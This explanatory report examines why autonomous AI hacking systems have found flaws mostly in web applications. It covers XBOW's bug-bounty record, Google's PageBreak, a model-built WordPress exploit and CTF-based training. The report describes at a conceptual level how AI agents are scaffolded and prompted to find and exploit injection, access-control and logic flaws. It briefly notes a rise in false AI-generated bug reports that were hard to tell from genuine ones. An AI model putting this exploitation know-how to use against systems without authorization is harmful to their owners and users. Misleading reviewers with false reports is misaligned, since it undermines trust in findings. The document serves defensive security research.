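# Why autonomous hacking systems have succeeded most often against web applications

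## Web flaws and the systems that search for them

An autonomous hacking system is a language model, with tools and controlling software, that finds and exploits flaws in other software without step-by-step human direction. These systems became known for hacking websites, especially in 2025 and through bug bounty programs, in which organizations pay outsiders to report flaws. HackerOne, which hosts these programs, calls the systems "hackbots", although its co-founder Prins also uses the word for AI assistants in *Welcome, Hackbots*.

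Why websites in particular? Any answer depends on what a web flaw is and on what these systems do when they look for one.

### How a web application works

A web application is a program that runs on a server and that people use through a browser. When someone clicks a link or submits a form, the browser sends the server a request in the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP). According to MDN's *Client-server overview*, a guide for web developers, a request contains an address, a method such as GET (to fetch something) or POST (to submit something), and often parameters, which are named values such as a search term. The application uses the address to determine which part of its code should handle the request. It then gets the data it needs from a database, puts the data into a page template and returns the page with a status code, such as 200 for success, 403 if the user isn't allowed to see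 the page or 404 if the page doesn't exist.

HTTP on its own does not connect one request with the next. To recognize a user who has logged in, the server gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends with each later request. The cookie typically identifies a session, the server's record of who is logged in.

The user controls everything in a request. *Examples of business logic vulnerabilities*, published by PortSwigger, a company that makes web-testing tools, says it is fundamentally flawed to assume that people will use an application only through its interface. An attacker can write requests by hand, with any address and parameters, and send them in any order. For example, if a menu offers quantities from one to ten, an attacker can still send a request for minus five.

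### Four flaws in an invented shop

Suppose an online shop has a search box, customer reviews, a page for each order and a discount code that each customer may use once. Each of these features has a flaw.

When a customer searches an online shop for a mug, the shop's code might write a command to its database in SQL, the language most such databases use, and paste the search term between two quotation marks. A customer who types "children's mug" would accidentally break the command, because the database would take the apostrophe for the closing quotation mark. An attacker can add SQL after the apostrophe to make the database return, say, passwords instead of products. This is SQL injection, which is possible here because the code pastes the input directly into the command. It is one of the injection flaws, in which a program runs a user's input as code or as a command. CS 161's *SQL Injection*,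 a chapter from a Berkeley security textbook, explains a thorough remedy: a parameterized query fixes the structure of the command before the input goes in, so the database never treats the input as SQL.

The review field has a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw, which is also an injection flaw, but here the code runs in another customer's browser. The shop copies each review into the product page unchanged, so if a review contains a script, the browser of everyone who opens the page is likely to run it. The University of Wisconsin's *Cross Site Scripting* uses this same case to teach the subject. Browsers normally prevent a script from one site from accessing a user's data on another. But the script in the review comes from the shop's own address, so it can do anything there that the customer could and send the customer's secrets to the attacker.

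CS 161's *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)* calls this kind stored XSS. In reflected XSS, the server repeats part of a request in its reply, such as the search term on a results page, and the attacker has to get the victim to open a prepared link. Filters against XSS are hard to write. A filter that deletes script tags misses other ways to start a script, and deleting a tag can join the text on either side into a new one. Searching for XSS therefore often means trying one input after another to find out what a filter lets through.

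A customer viewing order 1041 on a shop's website changes the number in the web address to 1040 and sees a stranger's name and purchases. Security specialists call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). It is the usual form of access-control flaw, a failure to check whether a user may see or do something. US and Australian cyber agencies issued a joint warning about it, *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (CISA, 2023). *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and Melo, 2026) gives a nearly identical example in which the code checks that a user is logged in but not that the requested invoice belongs to that user. The request doesn't look like an attack, because the owner of order 1040 would send the same one.

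The discount code has a logic flaw, meaning the code runs as written but breaks the rules the application was meant to enforce. The shop checks that the customer has not used the discount, applies it, and then marks it as used. A customer who sends two requests at the same moment can get both past the check before the shop marks the discount as used. Singh, in *How a Business Logic Vulnerability Led to Unlimited Discount Redemption*, describes a similar flaw at the payments company Stripe. A hacker sent parallel requests to accept an offer of $20,000 in fee-free transactions 30 times, for a total of $600,000 in fee-free transactions. The hacker received $5,000 for reporting the flaw, and Stripe's first repair left a gap of the same kind.

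Some logic flaws don't involve timing. In an example from PortSwigger, a shop takes 10% off orders above $1,000 and doesn't recheck the total after the customer removes items from the cart. A tester has to know what the discount was for to recognize this as a flaw. MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, an entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that such errors can be hard to find automatically because they typically involve legitimate use of an application's functions.

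### The contrast with memory corruption

Programs in C and C++, including most browsers and operating systems, can also have memory corruption flaws, which let an attacker read or write memory that the program should not touch. Lecture notes from Rutgers give the example of a small C program that sets aside 16 bytes for a name and copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A longer name runs over into the neighboring memory. That memory may hold the return address, which is where the processor continues when the current function ends, and an attacker who overwrites it can redirect the program.

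To turn such a flaw into a working attack, an attacker often has to arrange the program's memory first, then make the new address point to something useful. Modern systems make this harder by shuffling addresses and blocking the execution of code from memory that a program can write to. A wrong guess may crash the program. By contrast, an exploit for a simple web flaw often takes a few lines of code, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Languages common on the web, such as PHP and Python, also tend to handle errors without crashing, so the attacker can try again.

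### The loop of an autonomous hacking system

A language model by itself only produces text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes early tools such as PentestGPT, which could reason about an attack but needed a human to run the commands and return the results. In an autonomous system, software called the scaffold does this, and it also gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and budget.

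The scaffold can be quite small. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave their agents two tools, one for running commands and one for running Python programs, and a limit of 50 steps. For memory, each agent kept a running record of what it had tried and seen, and condensed it when it grew too long for the model to process.

Against the invented shop's order page, the loop would go roughly as follows.

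1. The system maps the site. It follows links and lists the pages, forms and parameters, among them an order page with a number in its address.
2. The model forms a hypothesis, in this case that the server does not check who owns an order.
3. The model writes a request for a neighboring order number, and the scaffold sends it with the cookie of the system's own test account.
4. The scaffold returns the response to the model. A 403 counts against the hypothesis. A 200 with another person's receipt counts for it, but a 200 with an empty page settles little.
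5. The model revises. It may try the same trick on the link for downloading a receipt, or give up the idea and return to the map.
6. A validator, which is a program or a second model, confirms the flaw before the system reports it.
7. The model writes the report, with the steps for reproducing the attack and an account of the harm it could do.

Real runs are less direct, as one agent showed in the experiments by Bouchari and colleagues. It was tested on a practice site with this flaw, and by its ninth step it had confirmed that the server accepted arbitrary order numbers. It then spent six steps on unrelated guesses, such as looking for an administrator's page. At step 22 it finally ran through the order numbers and found what it was looking for in order 300401.

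Maps can also grow large. The company behind XBOW, a commercial system of this type, reports finding 530 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) in one engagement where the client's team expected 15 to 30. No single agent handles that many well, so much of a modern scaffold exists to divide the work. In MAPTA, an academic system that *AWE* (2026) describes, a coordinator plans the work, other agents run commands in an isolated environment, and a validation agent tests each candidate attack by carrying it out.

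Ziegler (2026), writing for XBOW in *AI for Pentesting*, says that models do well with little help at writing attack inputs and adjusting them after a failure, spotting signs of known flaws in large amounts of output, and writing reports. They need a scaffold, or outside structure, for planning, validation and staying within safe limits. XBOW therefore restricts each agent's tools and checks each action before it runs. It also breaks the search for an IDOR into small claims that it can verify one at a time: that the page exists, that the agent can open an object on it, and that the agent cannot open a certain object when logged out. It does not count part of a site as covered until at least four agents have examined it. XBOW sells a scaffold, so it has an incentive to stress what models cannot do alone.

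In a more independent test, Bouchari and colleagues ran their agents on 30 web challenges, three times each, and counted a challenge as solved if any run succeeded. With the simplest scaffold, GPT-4.1 solved 9 and the newer GPT-5 solved 19. Adding a planner and an evaluator to GPT-5 left the total at 19, but raised the number solved in all three runs from 12 to 16 and cut the average cost of an attempt from $0.90 to $0.59. These results suggest that the choice of model had the most effect on what the system could solve at all, while the scaffold mainly improved reliability and cost.

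XSS challenges were the one large exception in the same results. The planner identified the flaw in every one, but the system failed them all because its scaffold had no browser in which to run a script.

### Where the systems are tested

In a penetration test, an organization has specialists attack its systems to find the weaknesses before criminals do. Ziegler stresses that a tester should examine everything, unlike an intruder, who needs only one way in.

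Tests also differ in what the tester knows at the start. In black-box testing, according to IEEE's *Penetration Testing*, the tester receives only the identity of the target. White-box testing adds the source code and documentation, and gray-box testing provides something in between, such as an ordinary user's account. For a flaw like the one on the order page, a tester with the source code can look for the missing ownership check, whereas a tester without the code has to infer its absence from what the server returns.

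A bug bounty program pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) also accepts reports but typically offers "thanks and recognition", according to HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. HackerOne's early 2025 rules for hackbots required human experts to confirm every finding before submission to either kind of program. "Autonomous" in that year's bounty record therefore describes the search for flaws, not the whole process of getting a report accepted. HackerOne had reason to be careful. Later in 2025, Prins wrote in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that the platform was seeing more false reports from language models, and that these were hard to tell from genuine ones.

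A capture the flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle whose solution reveals a secret string, the flag. Researchers like CTFs because they are safe and repeatable, and the flag makes scoring trivial. But a system attempting a CTF can rely on there being a flaw to find, which it can't do on a real site.

### Four explanations and a doubt

Autonomous hacking systems may have succeeded most often against web applications because hacking a website is close to building one, which language models already do well. Another possible explanation is that the models' training data includes a great many published web attacks. Web attacks may also be easy to check, which would fit the observation in HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* that hackbots do best on flaws with "clear input-output patterns". Or the systems may have succeeded most often against websites because people mostly pointed them at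 websites.

Autonomous hacking systems may not have succeeded most often against web applications. A single flaw, cross-site scripting (XSS), dominates the bounty record, and in 2026 AI systems also had striking success against browsers, operating systems and networks.

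## What autonomous systems have found in bug bounties and penetration tests

Most of the public record comes from XBOW, which sells tests by its autonomous system, and HackerOne, which sells access to human hackers and its own AI tools. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, but their figures are still the most detailed on what autonomous systems found on real websites in 2025, and each company's figures can be checked against the other's.

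### The 2024 test against human testers

XBOW's developers first tried the system on practice exercises that companies such as PortSwigger and PentesterLab publish for human hackers, and it solved 75% of them. The founder, Oege de Moor, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, a podcast by one of XBOW's investors, that the score seemed too good. He guessed that the model had seen the solutions in its training data. So the company had penetration testing firms write 104 new web challenges, each with a flag to capture.

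XBOW then hired five professional testers, from a junior to a principal with over 20 years of experience, and gave them 40 hours to solve the challenges. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) reports that the system and the principal tester, Federico Muttis, each solved 85%. The next-best human solved 59%. All five people together solved 87.5%, or 91 challenges, about three more than XBOW alone.

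XBOW was faster than the human testers, but the reported times don't measure the difference well. XBOW took 28 minutes for the full set of challenges. De Moor writes that the humans "needed 40 hours", but that was the limit the company had set, about 23 minutes per challenge. XBOW's 28 minutes may also represent many hours of machine work, because software can attempt many challenges at once.

XBOW beat everyone else on the easy and medium challenges but came second to Muttis on the hardest ones. De Moor attributes this to the creativity and sense of context that hard challenges require, and adds that most flaws in real software are of the easier kind.

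This was a remarkable result for August 2024, and the comparison with humans makes it more informative than a score alone. But XBOW commissioned the challenges itself, and each one was sure to contain a flaw. All 104 were also web challenges, so the test could not show whether the system was better at attacking websites than other targets.

### The HackerOne campaign of 2025

XBOW next searched open-source web applications, with access to their source code, and found previously unknown flaws. These applications are typically smaller and simpler than large production systems (Waisman, 2025, *XBOW on HackerOne*). Other security specialists asked how the system would do on live sites without the code. To find out, the company entered it as a black-box tester in public and private programs on HackerOne.

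XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* puts the total at nearly 1,060 submissions and gives the status of 1,044 of them.

| Status | Reports | Share of 1,044 | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% | The program dealt with the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | 29% | The program acknowledged the flaw but had not resolved it |
| New | 33 | 3% | The report had only just come in |
| Pending | 125 | 12% | The program's owner still had to review the report |
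| Duplicate | 208 | 20% | Someone had already reported the same thing |
| Informative | 209 | 20% | The program saw nothing that it needed to fix |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% | The report was invalid or outside the rules |

Programs had accepted 433 of the 1,044 reports, or about 41%, counting those marked resolved or triaged. Excluding the 158 reports that still awaited a decision raises the share to 49%. A duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else found first, and counting duplicates as successes gives 72% of the decided reports. The 72% figure is a fairer measure of whether the system can find flaws, though 49% is closer to what its reports were worth to the programs.

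XBOW's own counts contradict the same post's claim that program owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Owners had not yet ruled on 158 reports, and another 245 ended up as informative or not applicable. However, many of the informative reports went to programs whose rules exclude certain flaws, such as those in another company's software, and XBOW's own team withdrew most of the 36 that were not applicable.

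Many of the accepted reports went to vulnerability disclosure programs, which usually don't pay, rather than to bug bounties. XBOW says these programs received most of the triaged reports and acknowledged the flaws without going further. Those reports make up at least a third of all accepted reports.

Over 90 days, program owners rated 54 of XBOW's submissions critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so a third were high or critical. These ratings cover 885 submissions, but programs had accepted only 433 reports in the entire campaign. More than half of the ratings must therefore belong to reports that programs had rejected, marked as duplicates or not yet decided on, and it is impossible to work out from these numbers how severe the accepted flaws were.

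XBOW names nine types of flaw that the system found:

- remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on the server
- SQL injection
- XML external entities, in which a prepared document tricks the server into opening files or addresses
- path traversal, in which an altered file name reaches files outside the intended folder
- server-side request forgery, in which the attacker makes the server send requests on the attacker's behalf
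- XSS
- information disclosure
- cache poisoning, in which the attacker gets a site to store a harmful response and serve it to other visitors
- exposed secrets, such as passwords or keys

The list ends with "and more", so it may be incomplete. It includes no access-control or logic flaws by name, although "information disclosure" is broad enough to cover some cases where one user can see another's data.

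One of the finds was a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that employees use to connect to their company's network. The flaw affected more than 2,000 hosts. One flaw in a popular product can affect many organizations, so there may be far more reports than distinct flaws.

People helped before and after the search. Staff first worked with language models to turn each program's rules into a form the software could use. This sometimes went wrong, and one program that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. After the search, the company's security team reviewed every report, as HackerOne's rules required. The 41% acceptance rate is therefore a result of the system and its reviewers together, and would presumably have been lower without the reviewers.

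XBOW became famous as the first autonomous system to reach first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. In August 2025 Waisman announced that it had also come first worldwide for the second quarter. It ranked so high partly because it made so many submissions, 885 in 90 days, or almost ten a day. XBOW says the system can scan thousands of applications simultaneously, which no human competitor can do. First place shows that the system could find many real flaws in live websites, but not that it could find the ones the best human hackers find.

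### One system behind the best-known statistic

In its annual report, published that autumn, HackerOne (2025) counted more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents. Williams's summary of the report on HackerOne's site, *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, gives the total as more than 1,100 hackbot submissions, nearly half of them valid. XSS made up 78% of the valid ones, which is probably the most useful single statistic about what autonomous systems found in 2025.

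HackerOne's hackbot totals may reflect little more than XBOW's work. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, so if HackerOne counted them all, they made up roughly nine in ten of its 1,100 hackbot submissions. XBOW's 433 accepted reports would be 77% of the 560 that HackerOne counted as valid, and another 158 were awaiting a decision when XBOW made its count. Neither HackerOne's press release nor Williams names the systems behind the totals, and the two companies may have counted over different periods or defined "valid" differently. Even so, XBOW probably sent most of the submissions.

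If the counts do overlap in this way, they also allow an estimate of XSS's share of XBOW's own record, which the company did not give in its post. HackerOne's 78% comes to about 437 of the 560 valid reports. XBOW submitted 433 of the 560, so other systems submitted at most 127. Even if all 127 were XSS, about 310 of XBOW's reports, or 72%, would be XSS too. So XSS, which comes sixth in XBOW's list of nine flaw types, probably made up at least seven in ten of the flaws that programs accepted from it.

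All other types of flaw, including SQL injection, path traversal and broken access control, together account for about 123 of the 560 valid reports.

Human hackers were shifting away from XSS. Williams reports that XSS findings across HackerOne had fallen from a peak in 2024, while access-control flaws, including IDORs, were becoming more common. The hackbots' focus on XSS therefore did not just reflect what everyone on the platform was reporting. The choice of targets may partly explain why XSS dominated the hackbots' findings.

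XBOW benefits commercially if its system looks as broad and capable as a human expert, while HackerOne benefits if customers believe they still need its human hackers. Williams's statement that the "high-impact discoveries still come from human insight" fits HackerOne's interest. The counts are more trustworthy than either company's interpretation of them, particularly because XBOW's totals roughly agree with HackerOne's.

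Hackbots also submitted a very small share of the platform's reports. HackerOne (2026) bases its next annual report on 92,194 valid reports from July 2025 to June 2026, and the 560 hackbot reports from the year before would be 0.6% of that. HackerOne's overview of the 2026 report gives neither a new hackbot total nor a breakdown of the flaws hackbots found, so the 78% remains its latest such figure. That figure is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. According to the overview, reports of flaws in source code tripled in a year. AI tools that read code may have contributed, but HackerOne doesn't attribute the rise to them.

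### Penetration tests for paying clients

After reaching first place, XBOW stopped competing for it. Waisman explained that the company would concentrate on testing customers' software before release and would use HackerOne mainly to try out experimental features. This moved most of XBOW's work out of public view, because clients rarely publish the results of their penetration tests. Most of what is known about this work comes from accounts that XBOW chooses to publish.

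De Moor tells one of these in Sequoia Capital's podcast. XBOW was testing a large financial institution's site and found some of its PHP source code. The code signed its requests to another server insecurely, so XBOW could forge them. XBOW found nothing interesting on that server. It then found another address on the site and sent a forged request there, but the request lacked a parameter. XBOW took possible parameter names from some JavaScript code and tried them until one worked. The address turned out to be for downloading PDF files, and it would also return a file of passwords.

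The system used a discovery from one part of the site in another and recovered when its first attempt failed, which is a different kind of work from trying one input after another in a search box. De Moor said that XBOW was finding something similar every day or two. Nobody outside the company can check this because the client is anonymous, and de Moor was talking to an investor about the product. Still, the story is a reason not to treat the large share of XSS in the HackerOne reports as the limit of what the system could do at the time.

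XBOW has since worked on access control too, and Ziegler described its method for IDORs. But there is no public count of IDORs to compare with the HackerOne figures.

### Google's PageBreak

The largest result for web applications in 2026 comes from Google's tests of its own. Google's security team began piloting an agent called PageBreak in November 2025 and made it a full internal tool in January 2026, according to *Googleův PageBreak našel stovky chyb. Každou musel nejdřív dokázat* (Česáková, 2026). PageBreak has found more than 500 XSS flaws in Google's web applications, some on sensitive domains, compared with roughly 437 valid XSS reports from all the hackbots in HackerOne's 2025 figures.

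PageBreak's agent looks for a way an attacker could cause harm and passes its hypothesis to a validator, which is conventional software without AI. For XSS, the validator puts a test script into the suspected input and checks whether a browser runs it. Google reports almost no false alarms for the types of flaw that PageBreak checks this way, but the agent can still miss flaws, as Česáková notes.

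One flaw it found involved a JavaScript file on a Google domain. The server copied part of the requested web address into the file. It also stored the file in a cache to reuse for later requests, but it didn't compare that part of the address when matching requests to the stored copy. An attacker could therefore request an altered version of the file, and the cache might then serve it to other people. Finding this flaw requires connecting two behaviors that are harmless separately, so at least some of the 500 flaws were more complex than a page repeating its input.

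Automated searches for XSS are much older than language models. Google (2007) described an internal tool called Lemon, which listed an application's addresses and parameters, sent each of them strings designed to expose XSS and other flaws, and examined the responses. Google was already pleased with its results on XSS. PageBreak therefore found its 500 flaws after Google had been scanning for XSS for almost two decades. Many of the flaws may have been in newer code, but it is unlikely that all of them were, which suggests that the agent can find XSS that older scanners miss.

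The way an application is built matters too. *Google 推 AI 系統 PageBreak 自動揪自家應用程式安全漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that PageBreak found only two flaws in applications that use Google's "high-assurance" web framework. Google takes this as evidence that secure design works better than later repairs. PageBreak may equally be less good at finding whatever flaws the framework leaves, and it is difficult to separate the two explanations without knowing how many flaws there were.

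PageBreak also worked under much more favorable conditions than XBOW did on HackerOne. It relies on Google's single code repository and large internal scanning systems, and it can try its attacks on a copy of the application. Google itself believes a small startup would find this hard to reproduce. Google has not published a full list of the affected applications or a breakdown by severity, so the 500 may include many minor flaws.

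Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures of software flaws in general, not only those in web applications, and found that AI was changing which types are discovered. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, a SecurityWeek article about the analysis, reports that the flaws AI discovers are more likely to allow remote code execution. The abundance of XSS thus seems particular to AI's findings in web applications.

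### Access control, logic and the human share

On websites, autonomous systems have shown a clear lead in XSS and some strength in other injection flaws. The public record contains very little about access-control and logic flaws. XBOW's list of flaw types doesn't mention IDORs or broken business rules, although the company wanted to look like a complete replacement for a routine penetration test and so had every reason to include them if it had good examples. Waisman also presents the product as a way to free human testers for "the application-specific bugs that matter most", which include logic flaws almost by definition.

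The record is seriously limited as evidence on this point because it gives each flaw type's share of the reports rather than the detection rate, the share of existing flaws of that type that a system finds. A system that found half of all IDORs and half of all XSS flaws would still report mostly XSS if the sites it searched had far more XSS flaws than IDORs. Controlled tests can measure the detection rate because the researchers know which flaws are present.

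Work counted as human also involves a good deal of AI. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 70% of the researchers said they used AI tools. Williams says they use them to map targets, speed up testing and cut down on repetitive tasks. The hackbot figures leave out access-control flaws that people find with a model's help, so they understate AI's contribution to finding such flaws.

A researcher known as brutecat has done this on a large scale with Google's application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs request data and services. Google publishes machine-readable documents that list the requests each API accepts, but reading most of them requires a valid key. Brutecat and a friend collected keys from Google's apps and services, knowing that a key from one service often works for several others. The documents then showed them many endpoints where Google might have failed to check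 a user's permissions.

A model can then run the same access check across all those endpoints, a very tedious job for a person. According to TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline*, the AI amplified brutecat's expertise without replacing it, and the workflow still depended on manual validation. Brutecat claims to have earned $500,000 this way, but Google has not verified the total.

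## The view that attacking web applications is close to building them

Brutecat's work on Google's APIs consisted largely of reading documentation, writing requests in the right format and comparing the responses. Web developers do all of this every day. Autonomous systems may do well against websites simply because their models are good at web development.

This view explains the pattern only if skill at coding carries over to hacking, and does so more for web applications than for other targets. There is fairly good evidence that the skill carries over at all, but much less that it helps most against web applications.

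### What a developer already knows

To build the invented shop's search box, a developer writes a form in HTML, perhaps some JavaScript, server code in a language such as PHP or Python, and a query in SQL. A tester attacks it by putting a fragment of SQL in an HTTP request, often sent from a short Python script. The attack uses only what the developer already needed. A model that can build and debug the search box has also had practice sending requests to a server and working out from the reply what went wrong.

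A web application's reply is text, which suits a language model, and it sometimes includes an error message that reveals which database the site uses. Programs don't normally print the layout of their memory, so a tester attempting a memory corruption attack has to work it out with a debugger. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that none of the four models tested solved more than two of 12 exercises in exploiting compiled programs. One of the main causes of failure was that the models used debugging tools too little and guessed too much.

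Developers also know how code is supposed to look. Most web applications rely on a framework, a body of ready-made code that comes with rules for safe use, such as passing input to the database through a parameterized query. Someone who knows these rules will notice code that breaks them, and can repair or attack it.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) links hacking ability to coding ability in Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. According to the paper, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. As the developer, Anthropic is in the best position to know this. But coding is only one of the three causes the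 paper lists, and a model can learn about attacks from its training data without being explicitly trained to hack.

A 2025 exercise shows more clearly how understanding code helps. Irregular, a security company that tested several generations of Claude with Anthropic, used a website whose session cookies were numbers from 0 to 999, so an attacker could guess another user's. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 got stuck on the last file it had opened and tried irrelevant attacks such as SQL injection. Sonnet 4 worked through common web flaws and occasionally found the weak cookie. Opus 4 found the flaw by analyzing the source code. The older models knew the standard attacks, but that was little use without understanding this particular program. This is only one exercise, though, and Irregular picked it to illustrate progress.

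Tools made for programmers can also attack websites with little adaptation. In *How to use Codex for Bug Bounty research*, Pwnii (2026) gave OpenAI's coding tool Codex two of PortSwigger's practice sites and a program for inspecting web traffic, without revealing the type of flaw. Codex exploited an XSS flaw in under four minutes and a flaw in the handling of login tokens in 74 seconds. The model may have memorized some of what it needed, which de Moor suspected had also helped XBOW's early score on such exercises.

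### Two flaws in WordPress

WordPress is a PHP program that runs hundreds of millions of websites. In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber reported a flaw that lets an attacker without an account run code on a standard WordPress site. He found it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls it the first critical flaw of this kind in WordPress's core in nearly a decade. *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* (Poireault, 2026) reports that WordPress took the rare step of forcing updates.

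In Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), Kues describes giving the model WordPress's source code without the change history, so that it couldn't look there for hints. He told it that the code contained a flaw, and asked it to use up to four agents at once and to keep going for at least six hours. It reported an SQL injection that required no login. Kues didn't quite believe this, so he set up a fresh WordPress site on another server and asked the model for the administrator's email address. It retrieved the address within a couple of minutes, then took about four more hours to turn the injection into full control of the site. The attack took just over ten hours of machine time and used about $25 of a $200 subscription. Kues spent the next day working out what the model had done.

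The flaw fits the view that hacking websites is close to building them. WordPress lets a program bundle several requests into one. It checked all the requests in a bundle before carrying them out, but a malformed request could misalign the two stages, so that WordPress acted on input it had checked against the wrong rules. This is the kind of bookkeeping mistake in ordinary PHP that a careful reviewer might catch. To get from there to full control, the model combined WordPress's features for caching, drafts and plugins in ways nobody had intended, which takes a detailed understanding of how WordPress works. Kues thinks that models are very good at reading source code. His prompt told the model to read the code of the libraries WordPress depends on, because he had found that models otherwise tend to look things up.

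But Kues had adapted the prompt from one that OpenAI used to solve a famous problem in mathematics. Most of it describes how to run a long search by starting with varied approaches, recording them, abandoning those that stall, and having some agents challenge the findings of others. None of this is specific to websites or even to code, so part of the credit probably belongs to the reasoning and autonomy that Carlini and colleagues mention alongside coding.

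In November 2026 Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free models to find a flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours (*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 recommended WordPress plugins, particularly those that manage files, and Otto chose one with more than 40,000 installations. A model then told Otto to search the code for a term that Otto didn't understand. The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes the administrator never wanted. The AI also had to explain WordPress's standard protection against this, a token that helps check that a request came from the intended page. An outside organization confirmed the flaw 24 hours after Otto submitted it.

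Kues, an expert, chose the target and steered the search, so it is hard to say how much he contributed to the first success. Otto had no coding skill, so the models must have supplied it. But both stories became public because the attempts succeeded, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. The stories also can't show that websites are easier for models than other software. Otto avoided Linux because thousands of specialists already examine it, not because of the language it is written in.

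### XBOW's test of Mythos Preview

XBOW's evaluation of Mythos Preview in May 2026 is more useful for separating the skills involved, because the company varied what the model could access. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how XBOW freezes open-source web applications at versions with known flaws and lets its agents attack them. The system had 80 actions for each flaw, and each action was a script that could use standard commands or XBOW's own attack tools. The system passed only if it produced an exploit that XBOW could validate, so pointing to the right line of code was not enough.

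In a May test, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, the newest Claude model at the time. When both models also had the source code, it missed 55% fewer. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, gives miss rates from XBOW's benchmark three weeks earlier of 40% for GPT-5, 18% for Opus 4.6 and 10% for GPT-5.5. If the 18% also applies to the May test, Mythos Preview missed about 10%, roughly the same as GPT-5.5.

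The larger gain with source code suggests that much of the improvement came from reading code better. Ziegler was impressed by how well Mythos Preview writes code, and even more impressed by how well it reads code.

XBOW then repeated the test while withholding either the source code or access to the live site. Mythos Preview's performance fell further without the live site, even though all the flaws in the test are visible in the source code. Other models' performance fell even more. Reading code is evidently only part of the skill, at least when the goal is a working exploit.

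That goal partly explains the result. A model may spot a flaw in the code and still fail the test, because it is difficult to write a working exploit without once trying it out. The comparison therefore says more about exploiting flaws than about finding them. Ziegler also presents the result as an argument for XBOW's product. I would still expect the basic finding to hold, because there is similar evidence from a very different setting.<br>

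## The view that models learned from published web attacks

A model can be good at programming but poor at hacking. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave CTF challenges to two models specialized for software engineering. The larger one solved 12.7% on average, compared with 23.2% for a general model of the same size and family. The smaller one solved none, but it had stopped following instructions properly, so its failure is weak evidence about its hacking ability.

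Both models improved after the team trained them on material from published write-ups, in which contestants explain how they solved a challenge. The larger one rose to 26.3% and the smaller one to 16.7%. Models seem to learn something from published attacks that they don't learn from practice at programming. Perhaps autonomous systems do well against websites because so many people have publicly explained how to attack websites.

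### The public record

Anyone can learn to hack websites for free. PortSwigger opened its Web Security Academy in April 2019 with four topics. *A one million milestone for the Web Security Academy* (Stuttard, 2020) reports that thirteen months later it had a million users and nearly 150 practice labs on 15 types of flaw. Allthewriteups' *Academy* notes that most of the labs come with an official solution and some also have community solutions. PentesterLab's *Go Deep on Advanced Web Hacking and Security Code Review* advertises more than 700 labs and as many videos, which explain each flaw, how to attack it and how to fix it. Some of that material requires a subscription, so models have probably seen less of it.

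Bug bounties add accounts of attacks on real sites. The *HackerOne Disclosed Reports Dataset* contains 12,618 reports that HackerOne has made public, a small part of what hackers have submitted. Other published sources include textbooks, lists of ready-made attack inputs, and free manuals such as the Web Security Testing Guide from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation.

The best argument for this view is probably that published web attacks are easy to reuse, rather than that there are many of them. A web attack is often a short piece of text, and one that works on one site's search box may work on another's with small changes. An attack on a memory corruption flaw often depends on how one version of one program arranges its memory, so a published example needs far more adapting.

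It is much less clear that the web has the largest public record of attacks. In CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, reports of web flaws had overtaken reports of buffer overflows, the classic form of memory corruption, by 2006. XSS ranked first and SQL injection second. CVE's maintainers thought this was probably because web flaws were easy to find and exploit and there was a lot of poorly made web software. But this comparison is 20 years old, and it counts flaws, not explanations of how to exploit them.

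Web challenges make up a small share of the material from hacking contests, which is evidence against this view. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) uses an archive of 658 challenges from 50 contests. Only 21 are web challenges, while 163 involve attacking compiled programs and 228 involve breaking cryptography. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 10,000 write-ups and turned the most detailed ones into 1,996 questions, of which 218 were about the web and 459 about compiled programs.

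Archives may undercount web challenges, because a web challenge needs a working server and organizers usually shut theirs down. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) had to repair or discard 26 challenges from an older collection. Nine were web challenges, a much larger share than in the collection as a whole. Ji and colleagues also left out write-ups with images or links, which may have excluded many write-ups about websites. Even so, contests have produced a great deal of public material on other kinds of attack.

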